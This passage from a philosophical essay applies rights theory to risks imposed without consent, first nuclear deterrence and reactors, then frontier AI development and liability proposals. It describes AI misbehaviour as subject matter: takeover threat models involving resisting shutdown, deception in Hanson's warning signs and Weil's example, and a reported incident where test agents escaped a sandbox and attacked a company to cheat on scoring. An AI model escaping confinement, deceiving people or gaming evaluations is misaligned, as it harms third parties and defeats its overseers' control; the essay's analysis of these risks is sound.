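The theologian Paul Ramsey gave an example that weakens this reply. Suppose nobody died on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver had a baby tied to his front bumper. Even if the babies were safer than on an ordinary weekend, hardly anyone would think it acceptable to treat them this way. One reason is that we could make the roads safer in other ways, such as by enforcing speed limits. Residents can make the same complaint about deterrence if a less dangerous policy would protect them equally well.

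The political scientist Scott Sagan proposes that the United States aim its nuclear weapons at an adversary's military forces and senior leaders, and rule out reprisals against civilians even if the enemy attacked civilians first. City residents would then no longer be hostages, since the policy would not depend on threatening them. But people living near military bases could still die in large numbers, so the policy may do more to answer the objection that civilians are held hostage than to reduce the danger they face.

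The reply is also much weaker for people in other countries. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, points out that even if every citizen of an aggressor nation shared responsibility for its attack, people elsewhere who would be harmed by fallout or a nuclear winter would not. A farmer in a neutral country may have had little or nothing to fear from the conventional war, but the missiles expose him to the risk of a ruined harvest or a fatal dose of radiation.

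### A small risk every year

The chance of nuclear war in any one year may be low, but states keep their weapons for decades. If the chance is 1 per cent a year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one nuclear war in 50 years is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395, or about 39.5 per cent.

If the chance of war without deterrence were 2 per cent a year, the chance over 50 years would be about 64 per cent. If deterrence lowered the yearly chance to 1 per cent, it would be the safer policy but would still be more likely than not to fail eventually, as the cumulative chance of war would pass one half in the 69th year. These yearly figures are illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones.

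Decades without a nuclear war are only weak evidence that the risk of one is low. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without one. If it were 0.1 per cent a year, that chance would be about 95 per cent. Fifty years without a nuclear war would be more likely than not in either case.

A government that reconsidered every January whether to keep its nuclear weapons could, like McCarthy's Sunday driver, stay below a 5 per cent risk threshold each time, even though the combined risk passes 5 per cent within six years. But it is more natural to treat keeping the weapons as a single policy.

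Even a reliable estimate wouldn't settle which policy to choose. McMahan (1986) notes that someone who would rather be "red than dead" might accept a higher chance of Soviet domination in return for a lower chance of nuclear war. That may be a reasonable choice for a person to make about her own life, but the government that owns the missiles also endangers the residents of the enemy's cities and the farmer in the neutral country without asking them.

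### Threats and possession in human rights law

International law also treats threats and possession differently. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, interpreted the right to life in its General Comment 36 of 2018. It said that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is "incompatible with respect for the right to life" and may be a crime under international law. It also said that states must refrain from developing and stockpiling weapons of mass destruction and must destroy their existing stocks, "all in accordance with their international obligations", but states disagree about what those obligations are. In a 1984 comment, the committee said more bluntly that possession should be banned and recognised as a crime against humanity.

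General comments are authoritative interpretations, but they don't bind states as treaties do. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds gaps in other rules on threats. The UN Charter's ban on threatening force covers only some nuclear threats, and the promises some nuclear states have made not to threaten others with these weapons are often limited in scope.

The committee's position on the use and threat of nuclear weapons is close to Rothbard's, though the committee is interpreting a treaty and Rothbard appeals to natural rights. The committee doesn't say whether each person in a threatened city has her own claim against the state that threatens her. One could accept its comment and still think that deterrence is wrong mainly because it endangers humanity as a whole.

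### Power stations and their neighbours

If a nuclear power station exploded, its owner, like the art lover, couldn't confine the damage to wrongdoers. Block and Block nevertheless think that libertarian law permits the power station, because it isn't a weapon. They say that banning everything whose worst accident might hurt innocent people would mean banning aircraft, laboratories that study deadly viruses, and even baseball stadiums without roofs.

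They are right that this would ban too much, but it doesn't follow that everything that isn't a weapon is permissible. The cellar full of unstable explosive isn't a weapon, and its owner still may not keep it just because he uses it for experiments. A power station has to be justified by some combination of a low risk, a large benefit and a lack of safer alternatives.

Suppose that a station has a one-in-100,000 chance each year of releasing a large amount of radiation, and that a release would kill one in 100 of its neighbours. Over 60 years, each neighbour's chance of dying would be about six in a million. The electricity might easily be worth that risk, especially if the alternative is a coal station whose smoke would be more dangerous to the same people. The nuclear station would then leave its neighbours better protected, which is one of Steigleder's requirements. But risks accumulate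 across stations as well as years. With 400 such stations, the chance of at least one large release in 60 years would be about 21 per cent.

The owner of a nuclear plant also has to dispose of its waste. If a waste store has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking each year, the chance of a leak within 10,000 years is still about 1 per cent. If acts done long before people are born can violate the rights they later have, this risk counts, and it is harder to justify than the risk of an accident. The people living near the store in 9,000 years will get none of the electricity, and the company that buried the waste won't be there to compensate them. They might benefit indirectly if using nuclear power now leaves them a better climate. Otherwise, the best the present generation can do is bury the waste where a leak is unlikely and would do little harm.

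### Who pays for the worst accident

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act limits what the nuclear industry has to pay after an accident. Each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor. Since 2024, the insurance and contributions together have come to roughly $16 billion. Congress has promised to consider further help if damages exceed that total, but victims have no guarantee of full payment.

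Under the legal limit on its liability, the nuclear industry would pay about 16 cents for each dollar of damage from a $100 billion accident. On a theory that lets people impose risks if they pay for the harm, this looks like permission to impose the rest of the risk without paying for it. The limit is also worse in principle than ordinary bankruptcy, because it can protect an owner who could pay the victims.

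The shared fund makes victims better off if the owner responsible is worth only $5 billion, because without it he would pay at most 5 cents on the dollar. But the fund doesn't require a limit on liability. The law could make every owner contribute to it and also hold the one responsible liable for the rest. If his company were worth $40 billion, the victims could then collect much more.

The limit also raises a question about how small the risk is. With a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of an accident, the expected uninsured loss in this example is $840,000 a year, which the owner of a large power station could easily afford. If owners say insuring the remaining $84 billion would ruin them, either insurers think the risk is higher or the loss is too large for insurers to cover at any reasonable price. In the second case, the neighbours bear a risk that insurers will not, and a defender of the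 neighbours' rights can reasonably ask the owner or the taxpayers who use the electricity to cover it.

### Is radiation itself an invasion?

A nuclear power station emits a little radiation in normal operation. If any radiation that reaches people without their consent invades their bodies or property, the station would need permission from everyone its radiation reaches, even if it never had an accident. Lester debates this question with Walter Block in *Libertarian Philosophy versus Propertarian Dogma*, although their examples are radio transmitters and mobile phones.

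Block points out that bricks, water and the human body all emit low-level radiation. People can't sense it and it does them no medical harm, so he denies that using a radio invades a neighbour's property. Lester replies that natural radiation is irrelevant, because someone who switches on a phone sends radiation through his neighbour that wouldn't otherwise be there. He considers this an imposition, though a trivial one, and as with the wood fire, a ban would impose far more. Lester says the same about shining a torch on someone's house.

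Lester seems right that whether something enters a person's body can't depend on whether she can sense it. Reactor radiation makes this clearer than a phone does, since people can't see or feel even a fatal dose. Block can still say that radiation becomes an invasion when it does medical harm. But he and Rothbard would put the burden of proof on the person who complains, and Rothbard thought a court should stop a radio transmitter only if someone proved harm beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose a power station's emissions give each of a million neighbours a one-in-a-million chance of cancer. We should expect one of them to get cancer because of the station, but she could never prove that it caused hers. On Lester's view, the emissions impose on all million people, and the owner has to show that stopping the emissions would be worse.

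Block himself relies on probability when discussing aircraft. He says that flying, given its safety record, is a risk but not a threat, but that if the crash rate quadrupled and then quadrupled again, it would come close to being the kind of threat that libertarianism forbids. If a sixteenfold increase in danger can make an airline an aggressor, the same must be true of a power station, so calling it a power station rather than a weapon doesn't settle whether it violates rights.

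### Why the verdicts differ

The distinction between weapons and power stations may still matter for another reason. The danger from a reactor is a side effect of generating power, since a reactor that could never release radiation would work just as well. A nuclear state, however, needs its enemy to be in danger, or at least to believe it is, because a missile that everyone knew could never explode would deter nobody. This fits Lee's comparison with hostages, and it explains why the residents of a threatened city have a complaint that a power station's neighbours lack, even if both groups face the same chance of death.

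The objection that deterrence uses danger to people as leverage doesn't explain the complaint of a farmer in a neutral country. Nobody uses the danger to him as leverage, and deterrence would work just as well if fallout stopped at the border, so the danger to him is as much a side effect as the danger from a reactor. If he has a stronger complaint than the reactor's neighbours, it must be because a nuclear war is more likely than a bad accident, would do far more damage, or exposes him to a danger from which he gets nothing. These are matters of degree, so a reckless operator with a leaking reactor near a foreign border might wrong the farmer more than a state that keeps a few well-guarded warheads.

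## Does building dangerous AI violate the rights of people who have not consented?

The leaders of the biggest AI companies can't easily deny that they are imposing a risk, as the laboratory's directors could if they thought the physicists' worries were unfounded. In 2023 several of these leaders signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, agreeing that the risk of extinction from AI should be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If they are right about the danger, they are exposing about eight billion people to it and have asked hardly any of them for permission.

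### Why some people expect a catastrophe

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) gives the usual reasons for concern. Within years, companies may build a machine far better than any human at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and they may fail to give it the goals they intended. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, so it could end up killing everyone or permanently taking power from them. It wouldn't need robots, because it could persuade or pay people to act for it.

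Estimates of the danger vary widely. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the results, published in September 2026, had a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, though only about a tenth of the people contacted replied. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10 per cent within the next decade, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In an older exercise, forecasters with unusually good records put it at 0.38 per cent before 2100.

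Others reject the discussion itself. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone, and thinks nobody has shown that AI can keep improving itself without human help. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to answer an earlier AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted.

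### Paying everyone beforehand

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that even a strict libertarian can object to what the companies are doing. The argument of his 2023 essay on apocalypse insurance goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody may take what belongs to others without paying for it.
2. Suppose someone takes a large risk with other people's lives or property, keeps the gains if things go well, and leaves them with losses he can't cover if things go badly. This is a form of theft.
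3. After extinction nobody could pay or collect. An insurer could therefore sell a policy against it for next to nothing, and the policy would protect no one.
4. So a developer who risks everyone's lives must pay each person beforehand, and pay enough to make the risk worth her while.
5. A developer who can't afford this must stop.

The complaint in step 2 that the developer gambles with what belongs to others seems fair even if the AI turns out to be safe and nothing is taken from anyone. Suppose a clerk takes a client's savings to a casino, wins, and puts the money back before she notices. He has stolen from her although she lost nothing, because he gambled with something that wasn't his. But the clerk removes the money from her account, while the developer doesn't touch anyone's life unless the gamble fails, so calling the developer's gamble "theft" is partly a metaphor.

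If a person would accept $1 million for certain death, which few people would, compensation for a 1 per cent risk of death would be $10,000 per person. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be $82 trillion, not far below the world's annual economic output.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Payment to each person | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38 per cent | $3,800 | about $31 trillion |
| 1 per cent | $10,000 | $82 trillion |
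| 10 per cent | $100,000 | $820 trillion |

One reader of the essay arrives at a much smaller bill. This reader takes the 0.38 per cent estimate, values the world at twenty times its annual output, and lets the companies pay in 77 equal instalments between 2023 and 2100. If annual output is $100 trillion, they owe

0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $99 billion a year.

This values each person at about $244,000, which the reader admits is a vast underestimate because it leaves out the value of human life. Paying in instalments also assumes that the danger is spread evenly over the century. If the danger is concentrated in the first ten years, the companies will have paid only 13 per cent of what they owe by the end of that decade, and anyone the AI has killed will never get the rest.

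Even this cheaper formula requires large payments in other cases. The reader calculates that someone with a one-in-25-million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year, and isn't sure whether that is fair. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses might well pose such a risk.

Soares replies that he wasn't proposing a policy. He only wanted to show that, by libertarian standards, people who impose such a risk without paying for it are wronging everyone else. He would prefer an arrangement that gets companies to pay for the risk or stop without relying on coercion. He doubts that anyone can organise this, so as a last resort he calls for a worldwide halt enforced by governments.

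### Who sets the price, and who may refuse it

One objection is that nobody knows the probability. There are no past cases to calculate it from, and if a probability is just somebody's degree of belief, it isn't clear whose belief should determine the bill. Surveying more experts may not help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that answers from 241 language models centred on 10 per cent, but the models may simply be repeating what people have written. Soares suggests markets in which people bet real money, but nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die. A pessimist could instead take money now and promise to repay more if the world survives, but the lender would have to trust her to repay it decades later.

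Even the lowest of these estimates, though, means a bill of $31 trillion at $1 million per life. The developers couldn't pay that, so they gain little by pointing out that other people's estimates are higher. Häggström argues that developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, which fits the view that people who endanger others bear the burden of proof.

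A second objection is that some people would not accept the risk for any amount of money. One reader would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if they already had $50 million. Because a developer endangers everyone at once, one person who refused could stop the whole project.

Soares describes the payment as a trade, which either side may refuse, so everyone would have a veto. If people couldn't refuse and a court set the price, they would have to accept the risk whether or not they wanted the money, as the homeowner near the airport has to accept the noise. Soares points out that airlines already fly over our houses without asking each of us, but most of us tolerate this because the danger is so slight. If a man pointed a revolver with one bullet in 100 chambers at his sleeping neighbour and pulled the trigger, she would face a 1 per cent chance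 of death, and few people would think he had put things right by leaving her $10,000.

Some libertarians worry more about the officials who would set the price. They could punish a company for harm it hasn't caused, based on a risk estimate that nobody can check. An official who disliked the company could choose 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent and multiply its bill by 100. Another reader suggests relying on independent inspectors who have condemned some bad projects and approved others that turned out well, and treating a developer's refusal to allow outside inspection as evidence that its work is unsafe. These are good safeguards for reactors, because inspectors can build up a record, but it is harder to see how they could do so for systems more capable than any that exist.

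### Paying with the future

Soares allows developers to pay partly in shares of whatever their technology earns. If AI cures diseases and makes everyone rich, these shares could be worth far more than $10,000. But he says it isn't clear that the developers own the future they would be giving away. He also says that if a slightly safer company would produce the same benefits a little later, a developer should get credit only for the difference.

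The reader who calculated the $100 billion thinks this concession nearly destroys the scheme. A company that planned to keep 10 per cent of the universe's resources for itself could offer to keep 9 per cent instead and claim to have paid, though everyone would be in as much danger as before. But if companies are not allowed to pay this way, the price might prevent a project with a 0.38 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 99 per cent chance of creating a perfect society.

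A promise of future wealth is worth something to people who will probably live to receive it, provided they can enforce it. But it may be hard to sue a company that controls the most powerful machines in the world. Payment in cash avoids this problem. A developer who can only offer shares is asking everyone to risk their lives in return for wealth that depends on its business plan succeeding.

### Threats that are neither immediate nor violent

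One reader points out that the strictest version of the non-aggression principle may not forbid building dangerous AI, because training a program that might kill everyone in five years doesn't seem to be the immediate, overt threat that Rothbard required. The reader concludes that Rothbard's theory of rights is too narrow. That seems right, and a libertarian can accept it without giving up self-ownership, since Vallentyne rejects the imminence requirement and keeps the rest.

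Another reader describes a catastrophe in which nobody uses force, but AI systems gradually become better than people at every job and outbid them for land, energy and food. On most libertarian views, losing to a better competitor violates no rights, so people could lose everything without being wronged.

One reply is to give each living person a share of the universe's resources now, so that she will always have something to rent out. But a system much cleverer than its customers might talk them into selling their shares. The law could treat the sale as theft if the persuasion worked like mind control, but libertarians would have trouble explaining what was wrong if it worked more like very good advertising. Left-libertarians would have less trouble, because some already think everyone is entitled to an equal share of natural resources. Soares's argument is about killing, so it doesn't obviously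 apply to people who lose their power through bad bargains.

### Making developers pay for near misses

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about AI, and wants a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little damage if it is low. In *Foom Liability* he considers an AI system that improves itself very fast, changes its goals, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. He thinks that for every disaster like this there would probably be many near misses, such as a system that tries to hide its plans and fails. Owners who expected to pay heavily for near misses would also take more care to avoid the worst case.

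Hanson would hold owners liable for the harm however careful they had been, as the law already does with people who use dynamite or keep tigers. He would require them to carry insurance, and would calculate the damages as

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*.

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers that lawmakers choose, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. *N* is the number of these eight warning signs that contributed to the harm: self-improvement, acting as an agent, a wide range of tasks, deliberate deception, negligent monitoring by the owner, a great change in values, fighting the owner for control, and stealing other people's property. Suppose *M* is $10 million, *F* is 2 and the victims lose $5 million. The owner then pays $60 million with two warning signs and $960 million with six.

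A reply, also titled *Foom Liability*, says this proposal first looked like a nearly total ban on the most advanced AI. The reply ends up favoring the proposal over a ban, and would require the most ambitious companies to insure themselves against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

The legal scholar Weil (2024) makes a similar proposal in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. He imagines an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and recruits patients through deception and coercion. It harms 100 of them, at a cost of $100,000 each. A jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would let each patient collect another $20 million, so that the developer pays for the catastrophe it risked as well as the harm it did.

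He thinks a jury would be better able than a regulator to estimate the danger, because it would know how the system had failed. He also rejects a cap on liability like the one that protects nuclear operators, arguing that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

Neither proposal charges a company before anything has gone wrong, which should appeal to libertarians who distrust officials' guesses. But Weil admits that they don't work well if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning. The sums may also be too small. If only one dangerous system in ten causes a lawsuit before it causes a disaster, the damages would have to be ten times as high to have the same effect. And at $1 million per life, a 0.2 per cent chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $16.4 trillion, far more than the $1 trillion. No company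 could pay that even after a near miss, so bankruptcy limits punitive damages as well as ordinary ones.

Liability also protects people's safety better than it protects their rights. In Weil's example, the patients collect $2 billion for a risk that everyone else also bore. Hanson later suggested spreading part of the money more widely, which is an improvement. But a woman who never agreed to the risk still has much the same complaint after her neighbours win their lawsuit.

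### Asking everyone

Häggström imagines a taxi stopped at a drawbridge that is starting to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes and carry a 1 per cent chance of killing him and his three passengers. Any sane passenger would say no. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company deciding whether to release a powerful new model has even more reason for restraint, because far more people could die, nobody knows the probability, and the people at risk, unlike the passengers, have not been asked. He grants that a new model might do much more good than saving five minutes.

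Häggström doesn't demand zero risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI development, because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying a figure like this to each new model. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

Häggström does not think that each person should have a veto. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has argued that universal vetoes would prohibit any project affecting large numbers of people, and that anything less isn't informed consent, because people can't opt out. Häggström agrees that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't fit such projects. He concludes that developers need collective, democratic consent, which would take elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understood it, and he saw neither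 when he wrote.

### Can the benefits replace consent?

The opposing argument is that the people in danger also stand to gain. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that we are all going to die anyway and that advanced AI is the only plausible way to prevent it. He believes that most people would accept some risk of death for a chance of immortality. He also thinks it would be hypocritical to object on grounds of duty or rights, since we risk other people's lives whenever we drive to work. He says that anyone who replies that AI is more dangerous than driving is arguing about numbers and has become a consequentialist.

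The last point is mistaken. Someone can believe in a right against risk and still care how large the risk is, as McCarthy and Sobel do. On Sobel's illustrative rule, an infringement must do twenty times as much good as harm. Suppose, very generously to Decker, that AI would save the life of everyone it didn't kill. If it has a probability *p* of killing everyone, the developer needs

1 − *p* ≥ 20 × *p*,

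so *p* can be no more than 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. This rule uses numbers, but it condemns many gambles that a consequentialist would accept. It would forbid building AI on Hubinger's estimate and allow it on the forecasters'.

A fuller answer to Decker's main argument compares the deaths during a delay with the deaths the delay might prevent. About 60 million people die each year, roughly the expected number of deaths from a 0.7 per cent chance of killing everyone. If AI would end death and we count only people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 0.7 percentage points. Delay could easily do this. If five years of safety research cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, each year would lower it by an average of one percentage point.

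A rights theorist should distinguish between deaths an AI system causes and deaths that faster development would have prevented. A man killed by a company's system has a claim against the company, but a man who dies of old age in 2030 because it worked slowly does not, since it never owed him a cure. Similarly, nobody may take a healthy person's organs to save five patients, even though the patients will die without them.

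People don't all benefit equally either. Suppose that AI built now has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, AI built in 20 years has a 1 per cent chance, and both would cure ageing if they didn't kill everyone.

| | Build it now | Wait 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year-old's chance of living to get the cure | 90 per cent | about 98 per cent |
| Ninety-year-old's chance of living to get the cure | 90 per cent | almost none |

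The riskier vaccine in Frick's example gave every child the better prospect, so a doctor could justify it to each of them. An AI developer who hurries can justify the added risk to the ninety-year-old but not to the ten-year-old. This comparison also leaves out everyone who would be born later.

Even when a risk is good for someone, it is usually up to her whether to take it. A surgeon may not operate on a conscious patient who refuses, even if the operation would double her chance of survival. Doctors rely on what a patient would have wanted only when they can't ask her. Companies could ask people about AI, at least through their governments, and the answers might not be what Decker expects. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey by the AI Policy Institute in which 83 per cent of Americans favoured regulating or slowing AI development, though it isn't clear how many of them were considering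 the possibility of immortality. If Decker is right about what people would accept, a developer has little to lose by asking them.

Expected benefits can help to justify imposing a risk on people when they can't be asked for consent, or when the risk is too small to be worth asking about. A chance of several per cent that everyone will die is large enough to ask about, and people can be asked.

### Could a vote settle it?

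If a country held the election that Häggström wants and 60 per cent voted to go ahead, the minority could still have a complaint. Voting suits speed limits because drivers endanger one another, but the danger from AI comes from a few companies. Similarly, if a town voted by 60 to 40 to let a casino play Russian roulette with all its residents, the minority would still have a complaint, even if the casino promised everyone a share of the profits.

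A majority has much more authority to forbid the risk from AI than to impose it. A defender of voting could reply that any decision about AI affects everyone, so somebody has to lose. But people who didn't want AI may lose their lives if the country votes to go ahead, whereas those who wanted it lose benefits that no company owed them if the country votes to stop. The companies would also lose some freedom to use their own computers, but that freedom was always subject to other people's rights.

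It also matters who gets to vote. Most of the leading companies are in the United States, but an American vote would leave out about 96 per cent of the world's population, as well as American children, who have the most years to lose. A worldwide vote would be fairer, but nobody has a way to hold one. A national vote would still be worth something, since a government that asked its citizens would treat them much better than a company that asked nobody. But the farmer in a neutral country, whom the nuclear states endanger without asking, would have no say over AI either.

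### When AI agents have already broken in

The disaster discussed so far may never happen, but in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania, they found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to cheat on it.

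Hugging Face can complain about this without a theory of risk. If someone enters your office without permission and reads your files, he infringes your property rights even if he breaks nothing. On a view that protects even a penny or a pin, accessing a company's computers without permission must also infringe its property rights.

Who infringed the right is less obvious. Few people think that the agents themselves owed Hugging Face anything, so the duty must have been OpenAI's. OpenAI didn't intend the attack, but people can infringe a neighbor's rights without intending to, as when their dog gets through the fence and digs up the garden next door. If the law treats AI agents like tigers, OpenAI owes compensation however careful it was. If it treats them like dogs, OpenAI may owe compensation only if it should have known that its safeguards were weak. Either way, this looks like an actual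 infringement, and it was also a violation if OpenAI lacked a good enough reason to run the test as it did.

The attack changes the evidence developers should consider. Before July, a company might reasonably have believed that its agents would stay where it put them. A company that assumes this now, without much better safeguards, resembles the man who points a revolver at his neighbour without checking whether it is loaded. The attack doesn't show that such agents could kill everyone, however, and it gives people elsewhere no property claim of their own.

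### The developer who claims to reduce the risk

Some people work on dangerous AI because they think they are making it safer. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduces such risks. Companies have made similar claims. According to Häggström, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI started their companies because they distrusted OpenAI.

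Suppose a careless man is about to fire a revolver with two bullets at a sleeping woman. You could take his place and fire the same revolver with one bullet in it, which would cut her risk from one in three to one in six. If that is really the only way to stop him, you are probably justified, because you are making her safer. But you may not do it if you could simply take the gun away. It would also look suspicious if you earned a fortune by firing.

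A developer that uses this defence has to show that its work makes people safer than they would be if it stayed out, and that no less dangerous course would protect them equally well. Irving doubts the second part, because he thinks the companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could stop on their own. Nanda has a stronger defence than his employer, because as a safety researcher he is trying to reduce the danger. His work could still increase the danger if it gave a company the confidence to move faster.

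The first part is hard to show when several companies reason the same way. Suppose that a single developer working slowly would create a 5 per cent risk. Each newcomer lowers the risk by one percentage point because it is more careful, but raises it by two because everyone else speeds up. After three newcomers the risk is 8 per cent, although each can point to a real improvement it made. Weil notes that a court couldn't plausibly hold one company liable for pushing a rival into taking less care, so lawsuits won't correct this mistake.

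A developer who sincerely believes it is reducing the risk may be less blameworthy, but that belief doesn't by itself remove anyone's complaint. The complaint depends on the evidence the developer ought to have, and a company with billions at stake is a poor judge of whether the world needs it. In one online discussion, an Anthropic employee who helps make the company's models more capable said that this work probably reduces existential risk, but gave a 25 per cent chance that it is a horrible mistake. The people who would die if it is a mistake have had no say in whether to take that chance.

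A developer that relies on this defence must also stop if the reason for it disappears. If its rivals agreed to halt and outsiders could check that they had, the risk it imposes would no longer replace a greater one. To continue, it would need the consent of the people it endangers or some other justification.
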